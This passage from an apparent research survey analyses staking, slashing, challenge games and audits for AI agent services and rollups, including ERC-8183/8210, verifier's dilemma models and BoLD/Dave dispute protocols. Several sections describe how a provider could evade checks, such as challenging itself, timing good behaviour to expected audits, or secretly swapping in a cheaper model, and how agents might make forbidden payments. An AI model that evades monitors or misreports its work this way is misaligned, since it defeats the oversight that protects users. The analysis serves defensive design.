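Some systems send forfeited money to a treasury. Lido pools customers' ether and has operators use it to run Ethereum's validating machines. It sends penalties to its treasury if they are meant to cover Lido's operating costs. Tangle, a network where operators put up stakes to run services, has the accused operator's side post a bond to dispute a slash, and the bond goes to the treasury if the slash goes ahead. People can't easily manufacture claims on a treasury's behalf, but those who control it may come to depend on the income.

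The last option is to destroy ("burn") the money, though this may still benefit someone. Lido holds bonds as shares in the common pool and burns most of the ones it confiscates, so their value passes to everyone else who holds shares.

If deterrence requires an $8,000 slash for an $800 payment, the system could split the penalty by giving the buyer $800, repaying the challenger's costs and giving the rest to neither. Sharma ranks restitution ahead of any bounty or burning. In the draft's first version, a defrauded buyer recovered nothing from the seller's bond. By default, money left after the ranked payments goes to a destination outside the contract, because overpaying buyers would encourage them to fabricate challenges. Checking can cost about ten times the bond when it requires redoing the work, and Sharma pays for it from a separate fund.

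### Cheaters who challenge themselves

If anyone can file a challenge and the winner receives the stake, a cheating provider can recover its own stake by challenging itself. Suppose a provider posts a false result and an honest watcher challenges it. The provider can file a rival challenge from a second account and deliberately lose to that account before the watcher's challenge is resolved, so the second account receives the stake.

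Lee models this for rollups. The party that posts results has a deposit D, and each side adds a smaller deposit when a dispute begins. The winning challenger receives a share α of D plus the loser's dispute deposit. A cheater that wins against itself gets this reward back, so its loss is only:

(1 − α)D

If challengers receive 90% of an $8,000 deposit, the cheater loses $800. If they receive all of it, the cheater loses only transaction fees.

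In a rollup, a cheater who challenges its own false result avoids the penalty, so it can keep trying until a false result goes unnoticed. The system still discards the challenged result, whichever challenger wins. An agent provider that challenged itself would benefit even more, because it would also keep the gain from a payment that had already gone through.

The formula for the slash has to allow for this. If a cheater can always recover the challenger's share, the deterrence condition becomes:

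S > G/(q(1 − α))

For the $800 payment with q = 0.5, the required slash rises from $1,600 to $3,200 if challengers receive half of it, and to $16,000 if they receive 90%. No slash is large enough if they receive all of it. Keeping half of every losing stake therefore protects the provider's side of the system with a fairly modest increase in the slash, but it makes watchers more cautious, as the threshold of 0.68 shows.

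Hua and colleagues' system is less exposed because only the session's registered user can file a challenge. The provider can't take over a real buyer's claim, but it can register as a user of its own agent.

### Selling the right to win

Lee shows that a cheater can also auction the reward to honest challengers, without needing a second account. After the first challenge appears, the cheater uses a contract to promise the highest bidder that they will win the dispute first, and backs the promise with a deposit equal to the reward. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, wins the dispute and collects the reward.

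If everyone valued the reward at exactly R, competition would push the price up to R and leave the winner with nothing. Lee assumes small differences, with n bidders whose valuations are spread evenly between R − μ and R. On average, the winner gains μ/(n + 1) before costs, and the cheater's net loss is:

(1 − α)D + 2μ/(n + 1)

For example, with a deposit of $8,000, a dispute deposit of $500 and α = 0.9, the reward R is $7,700. With four bidders and μ = $200, the cheater forfeits $8,500 and sells the victory for $7,620 on average, for a net loss of $880. The winning challenger gains only about $40 from the $7,700 reward, and the watcher who first spotted the false result may get nothing.

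The cheater loses less when there are more bidders or the reward is larger. This is the paper's main result, though in places the paper describes the auction as raising the cheater's cost.

Lee's condition for joining the auction favors the cheater too much. Under this condition, challengers join if the winner's average gain exceeds the cost c of taking part, or μ > c(n + 1). But a bidder who doesn't yet know how their valuation compares with the others' has only a 1/n chance of winning, so the condition should be μ > cn(n + 1). In the example, bidding is worthwhile if it costs less than $10, while Lee's condition would allow up to $40. The number of bidders is therefore limited, but this hardly helps the system, because two bidders are enough to reduce the cheater's loss to about $933.

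Lee proposes two remedies:

- **Escrowed rewards.** The contract holds the reward until every dispute about the result has finished, then awards it by a fixed rule, such as who challenged first. The cheater no longer decides who gets paid by choosing which dispute to lose first. However, others can watch for pending challenges and rush in a copy before the original, so honest challengers may have to submit theirs privately.
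- **Commit and reveal.** Challengers first publish a hash of their decision together with a random number, and reveal the decision later. Nobody can copy a challenge they can't read. This requires extra transactions, and publishing a hash may itself hint that something is wrong unless challengers do it routinely.

Neither remedy fully deals with a cheater that prepares. The cheater knows from the start that its result is false, so it can commit to a challenge before anyone else has finished checking. If another challenger reveals, the cheater reveals too and competes for the reward. If nobody does, it stays silent and the false result stands. Lee's procedure has no penalty for failing to reveal. Even with a penalty, the cheater could enter many accounts and take a large part of any shared reward. Withholding some of the stake from all challengers is more reliable because it doesn't depend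 on identifying them.

### Provider bonds in ERC-8183

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for hiring agents on Ethereum. It was still a draft in September 2026. A client locks the price of a job in escrow, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator chosen in advance accepts or rejects it. The provider receives the money if the evaluator accepts the work, and the client gets it back if the evaluator rejects the work or the deadline is missed.

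The escrow holds the client's money, and the standard requires no bond from the provider. If the buyer hired the purchasing agent for a $20 fee, a rejection would return the $20, but the $800 would still be gone. Nobody can appeal, because the draft has no arbitration and treats rejection and expiry as final. The draft mentions staking only as a precaution against dishonest evaluators in valuable jobs.

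Developers can add a provider bond through a hook, an optional contract that runs before and after most steps of a job. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8183*, the developer of a system called AgentBond proposes using one hook to handle the provider's bond when the client funds the job, and a panel of three reviewers to settle disputes by majority vote.

Using hooks to hold bonds has two weaknesses. First, hooks don't run when a client reclaims money after the deadline, so if a provider delivers nothing, someone has to call a separate function to slash its bond. Second, the client chooses the hook, and a malicious one could block acceptance of good work until the job expires and the client gets a refund. A provider should therefore read the hook's code before trusting it with a bond.

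The main public argument about where a slashed bond should go comes from Moonbeam, an interested party that is building an escrow and assurance service on ERC-8183 but had not yet deployed the service's contracts. *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) says that the thread has converged on provider bonds, but that the proposed designs would burn a slashed bond. It argues that the bond should go to the injured party, up to the damage an adjudicator finds. It says buyers could then compare strangers by the guarantees behind them instead of by reputation, and nobody would profit from a failed job.

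The case for compensating buyers first, as Moonbeam proposes, is strong, and Sharma reached the same conclusion independently. But a provider that never loses more than the damage is deterred only if it is caught nearly every time. Moonbeam doesn't say what should happen to a penalty above the damage, so its proposal doesn't fully address deterrence.

### Assurance and collusion in ERC-8210

A second proposal, *ERC-8210* (Agent Assurance), adds the missing provider collateral. It lets a provider set aside money for a particular ERC-8183 job and name who may claim it. Its discussion thread opens with the example of an agent that pays $10,000 for a data analysis that never arrives. The escrow returns the $10,000, but the agent may have lost more because other work depended on the analysis.

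The proposal covers three situations: the provider fails to deliver, the evaluator decides wrongly, or the provider blocks payment after the job is complete. A resolver decides each claim and can approve part of the amount requested. To discourage spam, the core design allows only one claim for each piece of collateral instead of requiring a bond. After a rejection, the client can't file again until that collateral has expired or the provider has released it. Honest clients therefore don't have to put up a deposit, but a client who files before gathering all the evidence may waste their only claim on that collateral.

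The thread also suggests that the first resolvers should stake at least five times the largest claim they can decide. This fits the formula S > G/q. If someone offers a resolver a bribe equal to the whole claim, the threat of losing five times that amount deters the resolver from accepting as long as the chance of exposure is above 20%. The stake is too small if the resolver can sell six such rulings before anyone notices, because the bribes then add up to more than the stake.

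A participant from RNWY, a company that scores the trustworthiness of agents, pointed out that none of these stakes protects against one person acting as both provider and evaluator through two addresses. That person could submit worthless work for $10,000, approve it from the second address, collect the payment and recover the collateral, and the record would show a successful job. ERC-8183 also lets the client act as evaluator, so a client can reject good work and take back the money.

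A contract can require the client, provider and evaluator to have different addresses, and one developer reports in *ERC-8210* that their system won't accept funding for a job otherwise. But a participant in *ERC-8183* points out that a contract can't check whether different addresses belong to different people, and favours drawing evaluators at random from a staked pool so that a cheating provider can't choose its own evaluator. Another option is to check which wallets funded the addresses, though a careful cheater can fund them from separate wallets.

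The assurance proposal's author concedes that its first version would reject the client's claim in the $10,000 case, because the job looks complete and has no formal dispute attached. The author suggests allowing claims after completion if there is evidence that the parties weren't independent. *ERC-8183* records the author's view that if a staking system has already slashed the evaluator, the slashing should count as evidence for the claim but shouldn't approve it automatically, since systems slash for different reasons. A July 2026 update in *ERC-8210* (2026) reports that the draft code included seven of the 17 changes planned for the second version, but an editor had not yet merged the text of the standard.

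### One reserve behind many sessions

A stake that is large enough for one claim may be too small for several. Suppose a provider backs 50 open sessions with a single $10,000 stake, and each successful claim pays $1,000. If each session has a 1% chance of a violation and the violations are independent, the chance of more than ten violations is less than one in a billion. But a faulty update to the merchant list could cause violations in all 50 sessions on the same day. The first ten claimants would take the whole stake and the other 40 would get nothing.

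The provider can also empty the stake by filing claims against itself. If it knows that claims are coming, it can open ten sessions under other names, have the agent break the rule in each, and file ten valid claims. The adjudicator would find real violations, and the contract would return the $10,000 to the provider's accounts, along with the bonds. Hua and colleagues' minimum stake, a single payout, does little to prevent this if the provider serves many users.

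Recourse's limit on open exposure protects every claimant if each action counts toward exposure from when the agent takes it until the deadline for claims. If an action counts only once someone files a claim, the agent can take 50 actions before the first complaint arrives. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their usual reserve of ten payouts covers only about ten simultaneous claims, and they found the same limit in their simulations.

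ERC-8210 reserves money for each job separately. The provider's account always has to satisfy:

total funded = available + locked + paid out

When the provider commits $1,000 to a job, the contract moves that amount from "available" to "locked". If less than $1,000 is available, the contract refuses the commitment. According to the proposer in the *ERC-8183* thread, this means two jobs never compete for the same money. A provider that files claims against itself can recover only what it had set aside for its own fake jobs.

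The exception is an optional extension that lets another system slash the locked money. If slashing leaves $900 to cover an approved claim of $1,000, the contract pays nothing, because the core design doesn't allow partial payments. The paper requires such extensions to have another source of funds.

Separate reserves of $1,000 for each of 50 jobs would require $50,000, most of which would sit idle, while a shared stake might be only $10,000. For shortfalls, Bindschaedler and colleagues mention ranking the claims, dividing the money in proportion, or bringing in an outside guarantor. If all 50 users claimed against a $10,000 stake, a proportional division would pay each of them $200. The contract would have to wait for every claim before paying anyone, and a provider that also filed claims from 50 fake sessions of its own would get half the money back. An outside guarantor could pay the full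 $50,000, but would have to charge for the risk of a fault that affects every session at once.

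## Making sure someone checks

The formula for the slash, S > G/q, takes as given the chance q that someone catches and proves a violation. But even a very large stake won't deter violations if no one checks for them, and checking takes time and computing power.

### The verifier's dilemma

Suppose a watcher spends c to check an action and earns R for finding a violation, and a share p of actions contain one. The average profit from a check is pR − c, so checking pays only if:

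p > c/R

If checking an action costs c = $2 and catching a violation earns a reward of R = $400, checking is profitable only when more than 0.5% of actions contain a violation. If providers cheat less often than that, watchers lose money and stop checking, which makes cheating safe again. This problem is known as the verifier's dilemma. A reward alone can reduce the fraud rate to about c/R, but not to zero. Doubling the reward only halves the rate, to 0.25%.

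Conway and colleagues find the same pattern for opML. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, the provider cheats with probability C/(R + L). C is the cost of running the model, and L appears to be what a validator loses when fraud goes through. The provider therefore cheats less often when the validator has its own money at risk, but it still cheats sometimes.

Shi and Joo's conclusion that honesty is always the best strategy has the same problem, because a challenger loses money on every check if nobody cheats.

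*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) points out that self-challenges can also leave a diligent watcher underpaid. If the cheater's second account takes the reward half the time, R is effectively $200 and the fraud rate doubles to 1%.

### Landis's model

*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) describes a game between an aggregator, which posts a rollup's results, and a validator, which can challenge them. The aggregator posts either an honest result or a false one. The validator can pay a search cost to find out which, or skip the search and either do nothing or challenge blindly. If the validator successfully challenges a result, the aggregator loses its stake, half of which goes to the validator while the rest is burned. If the validator challenges an honest result, it loses its own stake.

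If searching is free, the aggregator stays honest and the validator never needs to challenge. When it costs money, a validator facing an honest aggregator saves by not searching, and the aggregator can then gain by cheating. Landis concludes that honesty with constant checking, the behaviour rollups rely on, isn't an equilibrium.

This conclusion holds, but the paper's worked example contains a mistake. With the stakes scaled to $2,400, a search costs $100 and an undetected false result earns the aggregator $57,600. In Landis's solution, the aggregator cheats about 30% of the time, and the validator skips the search a fifth of the time, usually challenging blindly instead. At that fraud rate, a search earns $262.50 on average and a blind challenge loses $1,312.50, so the validator would search every time. Landis set the validator's total payoff to zero, but in an equilibrium every option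 the validator uses must have the same average payoff.

With this corrected, the aggregator cheats one time in 12, which is again c/R ($100/$1,200). The validator skips one search in 25 and never challenges blindly. Together, these rates mean that about one result in 300 is false and goes unchecked.

In the corrected model, a harsher penalty reduces checking but not cheating if none of the extra money goes to the validator. If a caught aggregator loses $57,600 but the validator still receives $1,200, the aggregator cheats as often as before, because the validator's costs and rewards haven't changed. The validator now skips half its searches, so one result in 24 is false and unchecked. Real providers and watchers won't follow these probabilities exactly, but a designer who raises the penalty should also raise the watcher's reward or pay for checking in some other way.

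At the same time, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) studied a similar game with several validators in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*. They also found no equilibrium in which everyone follows a fixed strategy, unless outside parties take part. But they found that checking every time becomes an equilibrium if validators can earn rewards without finding a false claim and the chance of earning them is high enough.

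### When every watcher waits for another

Some watchers have reasons to check besides a reward. Landis mentions frequent users who want to know that their own transactions are safe. These users face a free-rider problem, because each benefits when anyone checks and would rather leave the checking to someone else.

Let V be the benefit to each of n watchers if at least one checks, and let the cost c be 5% of V. In the symmetric equilibrium, every watcher checks with the same probability a. A watcher who checks gets V − c. One who doesn't gets V unless all the others also stay idle. These options are equally good when:

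(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/V = 0.05

The chance that nobody checks is then (1 − a)ⁿ, or 0.05 raised to the power n/(n − 1).

| Watchers | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 95% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 53% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.9% |

Adding watchers makes it more likely that nobody checks, even though the average total number of checks rises from 1.9 with two watchers to 2.8 with ten. Mamageishvili and Felten likewise find that the smallest workable number of validators gives the lowest chance of failure. A large number of registered watchers is therefore poor evidence that anyone is checking.

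The group could avoid this by agreeing that one member always checks. But Tas, Adler and colleagues (2022) warn in *Accountable Safety for Rollups* that designated watchers become a central point of failure, because an attacker knows whom to bribe or knock offline. An attacker may identify even undeclared watchers from the data they download.

### Paying for checks when nobody cheats

Tas and colleagues argue that a system has to reward checking, or punish inaction, whether or not the check turns up fraud. Designers have proposed four ways to do this.

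| Remedy | Why a watcher checks when nobody cheats | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate errors | Finding a planted error earns a prize | Whoever plants the errors |
| Attention tests | Failing a test costs money | Mostly watchers, who pay for constant checking |
| Paid watchers | Each completed check earns a fee | Usually users |
| Random audits | The system assigns the check | Usually users |

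According to Tas and colleagues, Truebit occasionally forces the party posting results to post a false one, so that watchers have something to find. If one result in 100 contains a planted error and finding it earns a $300 prize, a check that costs $2 earns $3 on average. Landis notes that someone has to pay for the stakes lost on planted errors, and that if only certain parties plant them, watchers may check only those parties.

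An agent provider could plant a fake record of an $800 payment to an unlisted merchant, though it couldn't sensibly plant a real payment. It would need to commit to the list of fakes in advance, for example by publishing a hash of the list. Otherwise, a provider caught making a real forbidden payment could claim the payment was a test.

Landis also suggests hiding prizes in honest results where only a proper search would find them. These "Easter eggs" make searching worthwhile if their average value at least covers the cost of searching, and they don't require anyone to post a false result.

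Paying watchers directly is simpler, but a watcher can take the fee and approve everything without looking. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking language model outputs, requires each verifier to commit to its computation before learning which parts it must reveal. A verifier that did no work has almost no chance of producing the right values, and it loses money if it fails. Verification jobs also look the same as ordinary ones, so machines can't work carefully only on the checks.

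Yao and colleagues pay TAO's committee members a fixed fee whatever they decide. The fee gives members no financial reason to favour either side, but unlike VeriLLM's payments, it doesn't depend on proof that they did the work.

### A randomized attention test

Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes a test called RAT that penalises validators who aren't following a rollup:

1. The proposer, which posts the rollup's results, posts a hash of its current state as usual.
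2. The contract decides at random whether to hold a test and, if so, picks one validator.
3. The validator has a limited time to send the two hashes that combine to give the posted one.
4. The contract combines them and compares the result. A match passes the test, and no answer costs the validator a penalty. A mismatch starts a dispute, because either the proposer or the validator has the wrong state.

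If there are N validators and the contract holds a test with probability π, each validator faces a test with probability π/N. Staying attentive costs c per round, and missing a test costs a penalty K. Attention is worthwhile if:

c ≤ πK/N

This condition doesn't depend on what other validators do, so nobody can avoid the penalty by relying on someone else to check. But the contract has to test more often as the group grows, because each validator is less likely to be selected.

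Lee estimates the cost of attention at $600 a month, or about $0.139 a round with one round every ten minutes. For ten validators and a penalty of $498, the contract has to hold a test in 0.28% of rounds, or about 0.4 tests a day, so each validator would face a test about every 25 days. (Lee gives 74.7 days, which fits a monthly cost of $200.) These figures come from a model, and Lee reports no trial on a working rollup.

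In the model, the tests work even if a dishonest proposer can block them whenever it posts a false result. Validators can't predict when that will happen, so the tests during honest periods give them a reason to check every result.

Passing a test is not conclusive, however. If the time limit is long, a validator can stay idle and catch up only when the contract selects it. Several validators could also share one machine's answers. Lee acknowledges that a validator that follows the rollup correctly may still be unable to file a fraud proof, and cites a configuration problem on the Kroma rollup in 2024.

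People who watch an agent's records would need a different question, one that asks for a value they could get only by running the rule. If they were asked only whether the rule was satisfied, someone who never opened the records could answer "satisfied" every time and usually be right.

### Random audits

Random audits give designers a known minimum for q, so they don't have to guess it. If an auditor checks every payment with a 10% probability and always recognises a violation, q is at least 10%. For the $800 payment, a slash of more than $8,000 is enough.

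Audits save much less work when the possible gain is far larger than the stake. In Landis's model, where a caught aggregator also loses the gain, the audit rate has to exceed z/(z + s), where z is the gain and s the stake. If the gain is 24 times the stake, auditors have to check more than 96% of results.

Low audit rates can give a false sense of security. Suppose an agent makes 20 forbidden payments and an auditor checks 5% of all payments, choosing each independently. The chance of catching at least one is:

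1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

But on average the auditor catches only one of the 20 violations. If each payment earned the provider $800, it gained $16,000 and can expect to be slashed once, so the slash still has to exceed $16,000 to deter it. The 64% chance of catching at least one violation matters more if a single proven violation ends the provider's contract. Raising that chance to 95% would take an audit rate of about 14%.

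How the auditor samples also matters. If all 20 payments happened in one session and the auditor picks 5% of sessions instead of 5% of payments, the chance of catching any of them is only 5%. The auditor should also choose the sample after a checkpoint has fixed the record. Otherwise, the provider could behave well only when it expects an audit.

EigenAI's version is the light audit, in which a user or watcher asks a small, randomly chosen group of verifiers to rerun a request. Small bounties from usage fees may pay for their work. A light audit can't itself trigger slashing, so if the results differ, someone still has to file a full challenge. Alves and colleagues leave the frequency of audits to the system's governance, so q in the formula has no value until governance sets a rate. TAO, by Yao and colleagues, also combines random audits with voluntary challenges and charges users for the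 audits through service fees.

### Who can watch private records

Unlike a rollup's inputs, an agent's records are often private. In EigenAI, the client can read the request and the answer, but an outside auditor sees only hashes, receipts and signatures. The auditor can confirm that the provider published a signed record, but can't tell whether its contents look suspicious. Outsiders can therefore pick requests at random for a private rerun, but can't search the records for violations.

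Often only the affected user can check an agent's action. But users of Hua and colleagues' system hold only hashes, so the buyer first has to learn about the $800 payment elsewhere, such as from a card statement.

A single watcher has no one to free-ride on but still faces the verifier's dilemma. If reading a monthly statement takes $5 worth of the buyer's time and a successful claim pays $1,000, the payout alone justifies reading only if more than one month in 200 contains a violation. A buyer who has never seen a violation may reasonably stop reading.

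If the buyer gets a notice of every payment with the merchant's name and the amount, software can check these against the approved list with almost no effort from the buyer. The buyer needs a copy of that list, which Hua and colleagues' design lets the provider keep private. The notice should come from a source the provider can't block, such as the buyer's bank. Alternatively, the provider could send the payment details with the pre-action checkpoint, and the buyer's software could recompute the hash before letting the payment go ahead.

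The buyer also needs to see the disputed entry before deciding whether to risk a bond. In Hua and colleagues' procedure, the provider sends the record to the adjudicator after a challenge, which is too late to help the buyer decide.

A user could also give a professional watcher access to the records. One service could check thousands of users' sessions cheaply, but it would learn what they all buy. Isolated hardware like EigenAI's could limit this exposure by decrypting a record, running the rule on it and revealing only the verdict.

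None of this helps people outside the session. If an agent emails a customer's details to a stranger, the customer receives no checkpoint and can't file a challenge. The company that uses the agent can, but it may prefer not to draw attention to the leak. A system meant to protect such people has to notify them and let them, or someone acting for them, file a claim.

### Adaptive audits and reputation

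With a fixed audit rate, a provider with a long clean record is audited as often as one that has just been caught cheating. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows why this can be a problem when a provider answers many requests with the same stake.

Suppose the stake is $10,000, auditors check 1% of the time and each detected violation costs 20% of the remaining stake. The average penalty for cheating is $20. If using a cheaper model saves $20, the provider breaks even. But after it is caught once, its stake falls to $8,000 and the average penalty to $16. Cheating still saves $20, so the provider can now profit by continuing to cheat.

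Shang and colleagues estimate that constant cheating would raise earnings by 1.5% to 8% in three systems, including EigenAI and VeriLLM, even though all three pass the usual single-round test. These estimates look too high. One check uses the paper's EigenAI-like values, with the audit rate and slash from the example, a saving of a quarter of the provider's reward, and a 95% discount factor (roughly the chance that the provider stays another day). At the smallest stake that passes the single-round test, the paper's formula gives a profit from constant cheating of only about 0.9%, and raising the stake by 3.8% removes it. That stake is 125 times the reward per round. The paper treats 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward as typical, and a provider with a stake that large would lose money by cheating constantly.

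The proposed remedy has three parts:

- **Adaptive audits.** Each provider has a suspicion score based on unusual outputs, changes in workload or response time, and disagreement with other providers. The audit rate is c₀ + β × score. With a baseline c₀ of 1% and β = 0.5, a score of 0.1 raises the rate to 6%.
- **Penalties that depend on reputation.** The slash rises from 20% of the stake for a provider with a clean record to 50% for one that auditors have caught cheating. Each clean audit improves the record.
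- **Delayed withdrawal.** The stake becomes free only gradually, so a provider can't cheat and leave at once with all its money.

In one calculation, which assumes a stake of only 30% of one round's reward, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cuts the baseline audit rate needed from 37% to 14.5%. But Shang and colleagues find that the trade-off disappears when the stake is about 120 times the reward. With EigenAI-like audit rates and the 95% discount factor, the full mechanism reduces the stake needed by about 7%.

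Their simulations also show that adaptive audits can't make up for a weak penalty. In a stress test, the team cut the basic slash to 10%, compared with 50% in the ordinary system. A provider that cheated and then left gained 11.8% under the ordinary system, 18.2% with adaptive audits alone and 9.3% with all three parts. With a 20% slash and all three parts, cheating and leaving was no longer profitable, but steady cheating still gained 2.9%. That gain fell to zero with a 30% slash.

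Taking the whole stake after one detected violation made every cheating strategy unprofitable, but one false alarm would then ruin an honest provider.

Adaptive audits work only if cheating leaves traces. The team measured these traces using nine pairs of Qwen2.5 models, in which a cheaper model secretly replaced the agreed one in some answers. The suspicion signal rose with the share of replaced answers, and rose fastest when that share was small. A substitute that matched the agreed model on every signal would escape the extra audits. A purchasing agent that makes a single $800 payment to an unlisted merchant might also escape them, since one payment creates no pattern. A designer could add signals such as payments to first-time merchants, but the experiments cover only swapped models.

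A provider with a bad record may also register again under a new name. According to the paper's stated result, the starting level of suspicion must be above a certain value to prevent this, but the proof implies that it must be below that value. Until someone resolves the contradiction, designers shouldn't rely on the paper's formula.

Shang and colleagues assume an honest verifier and leave challengers' incentives as an open problem. Their audit rates specify how often auditors should check each provider, but a system would still need something like VeriLLM's commitments to show that the auditors did the checks.

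## Setting the length of the challenge window

A buyer who discovers the $800 payment the day after the challenge window closes gets nothing, so the chance of detection, q, depends on how long the window stays open as well as on who is checking. A longer window gives checkers time to catch more violations, but it ties up the provider's stake for longer.

### What has to happen before the deadline

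For the $800 payment, the window has to leave time for four steps:

1. **Noticing the payment.** A notice from the bank might arrive within minutes, while a monthly statement can take weeks.
2. **Getting the evidence.** The buyer needs the newest checkpoint and perhaps a receipt from the card processor.
3. **Preparing the challenge.** The buyer works out which rule the agent broke and raises the money for the bond. If the dispute is about a computation, the challenger also has to rerun it. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) therefore ties the right length for a rollup partly to how much computation one batch of transactions may contain.
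4. **Getting the challenge onto the ledger.** The ledger may be congested, or someone may pay to keep the challenge out.

Research on rollups has concentrated on the last step. Lee points out that this work assumes an attentive validator who is ready to start a dispute. That assumption is fair when software checks every new result against its own, but a buyer who has to spot a strange merchant on a statement may well spend most of the window on the first step.

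The window should cover filing a challenge but not deciding it. If one deadline covered both, a provider could win by answering slowly, and a challenge filed on the last day would be worthless. In Recourse, Bindschaedler and colleagues set separate deadlines for the recovery step, for submitting a claim and for disputing it. If these ran consecutively for two, seven and three days, a buyer would see a seven-day window, but the provider's money could be tied up for twelve days, or longer if the claim went to arbitration.

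### A model for the purchasing agent

A simple model shows how the two costs of a window trade off. Its figures are assumptions chosen for illustration. Suppose 1% of the agent's payments break the rule, each violation costs the buyer $800, and the time until someone notices follows an exponential distribution with an average of two days. The chance that someone notices within W days is then:

q = 1 − e^(−W/2)

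The first cost comes from violations that nobody notices in time. It averages 0.01 × $800 × e^(−W/2), or 8e^(−W/2) dollars per payment.

The second cost comes from the stake. The deterrence formula requires about $800/q, which the provider locks up for W days. If locked capital costs 8% a year, this comes to (800/q) × 0.08 × W/365, or about 0.175W/q dollars. The total cost per payment is:

C(W) = 8e^(−W/2) + 0.175W/(1 − e^(−W/2))

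| Window | Violations noticed in time | Stake needed | Cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 39% | $2,033 | $5.30 |
| 3 days | 78% | $1,030 | $2.46 |
| 6.5 days | 96% | $832 | $1.50 |
| 14 days | 99.9% | $801 | $2.46 |
| 30 days | Almost 100% | $800 | $5.26 |

The cost per payment is lowest with a challenge window of about 6.5 days, and any window between five and eight days costs at most 12 cents more.

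Noticing violations sooner makes a much bigger difference. If detection takes an hour on average instead of two days, the best window is about seven hours and the cost falls to about six cents. A provider that wants a short window should therefore start by promptly notifying buyers of every payment.

The result also depends on how discovery delays are distributed. Suppose the buyer reads a statement once every 30 days, so that a violation is equally likely to be discovered at any point in the following 30 days. Only 22% of violations are then discovered within a 6.5-day window, which costs about $11.50 per payment. The best window is the full 30 days, which costs $5.26 per payment. Shortening it saves nothing on capital, because the stake has to grow by the same factor.

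The model leaves out several things:

- It allows no time for the steps after noticing, so a designer has to add that time to the result.
- It assumes that someone eventually notices every violation.
- It gives each payment its own stake instead of sharing one stake among many payments.
- It ignores false claims, the cost of disputes and the stake that a dispute keeps locked after the window closes.
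- It sizes the stake to deter deliberate cheating but keeps the violation rate at 1% however large the stake is. If the violations are all accidents, an $800 stake is enough to compensate the buyer, and the best window becomes about 6.3 days.

### Windows in use

Rollups have settled on about a week, which is close to the model's answer, but for a different reason. The week is a judgement about how quickly users could organise against an attacker who controls enough of Ethereum's stake to decide which blocks the network accepts. According to Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, the Ethereum community widely accepts that such an attack could not last more than seven days before users responded by splitting off a new version of the ledger.

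*BoLD*, the technical guide to the Arbitrum rollup's dispute protocol, gives a challenge window of 6.4 days, which Arbitrum's governing body can change. Cartesi's dispute protocol, Dave, uses one week. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (*Dave*, 2024) set the window equal to the total time they assume an attacker can keep transactions off the ledger.

Systems for agents use shorter windows. The developer of AgentChain announced a 24-hour window in the discussion thread for ERC-8004, the standard by De Rossi and colleagues. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's large trades wait about 13 minutes before they go through.

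| System | Window | What someone can challenge | Reason for the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum One | 6.4 days | A result posted by the rollup | Censorship of up to about a week |
| Dave | One week | A result posted by a rollup | Censorship of up to a week in total |
| AgentChain | 24 hours, or up to 48 when the ledger is congested | A computing result | The developer considers a day enough for high-value jobs |
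| Ramil and colleagues' example | 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes | A trade above $10,000 that hasn't happened yet | Longer than the ledger takes to finalise a transaction |
| Recourse | Set in each contract | A claim for compensation | The parties choose |

The adapter that connects AgentChain to ERC-8004 runs on a test network, but extending the deadline during congestion is sensible because it gives the challenger extra time only when the ledger is slow. None of the reasons in the table involves the time people take to notice an agent's mistakes, which has the largest effect in the model.

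### How attackers delay finality

Even if nobody objects, an action can't become final until the challenge window closes. In a delay attack, the attacker prolongs a dispute by posting false claims or challenges that it expects to lose, sacrificing the bonds. It might do this to hurt a competitor, or to freeze other people's money while prices move.

Arbitrum's earlier protocol was vulnerable to delay because an honest party had to defeat challengers one at a time. If each contest took a week, ten challengers could hold up a result for ten weeks, and one attacker could pose as all ten. Only approved validators could take part, which limited the danger.

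BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay) lets anyone take part and runs the contests in parallel. Each bond supports a result rather than one person's case, so any number of honest parties can defend the same result together.

Giving each claim its own clock stops an attacker from stalling. The clock runs while nobody contests the claim and stops when a rival claim appears. When the honest side answers by splitting its claim in half, the clocks on the new halves run until the attacker responds. The contract accepts a claim once it has accumulated a full challenge period of uncontested time. For example, if the period is 6.4 days and an attacker challenges an honest claim after six uncontested days, then stops responding, the honest side needs only another 0.4 days of uncontested time to win.

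Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* puts the limit at about 14.8 days. This includes a challenge period of 6.4 days to open a dispute, another of about the same length to finish it, two days in which a security council can intervene, and a little computing time.

Changing the rules can cause delays too. When Arbitrum switched to BoLD, the challenge period started again for every withdrawal in progress. Someone who had already waited two days had to wait another 6.4 days.

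BoLD's limit holds only if the honest side can afford to continue the dispute. Posting a result on Arbitrum One requires a bond of 3,600 ether, though Arbitrum lets people pool money for the bond. Nehab and colleagues calculate that the defenders need at least 13.4% of what an attacker is willing to lose. An attacker with about 7.5 times the defenders' money could therefore exhaust their funds and get a false result accepted. Nehab and colleagues designed Dave, an alternative to BoLD, so they have an interest in this comparison.

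Dave accepts a longer delay in return for much cheaper defence. It works in rounds:

1. Everyone with a different result posts a claim and a bond.
2. The system divides the claims into small groups, and the claims in each group compete in pairs.
3. A claim that beats every other claim in its group wins the round for that group. The other claims each get a mark against them.
4. The system eliminates a claim only after it has lost so often that censorship can't be the explanation.
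5. The rounds continue until one claim remains and at least a week has passed.

The fourth step keeps Dave fast. An attacker might censor an honest player and make it miss a deadline, so a protocol that eliminated claims after one loss would have to allow a week for every round. In an earlier protocol by two of the same researchers, the attacker could censor for another week in each round, which made disputes very long. Dave's rounds are much shorter than a week, because an attacker who can censor for only one week in total can't disrupt enough of them to eliminate the honest claim.

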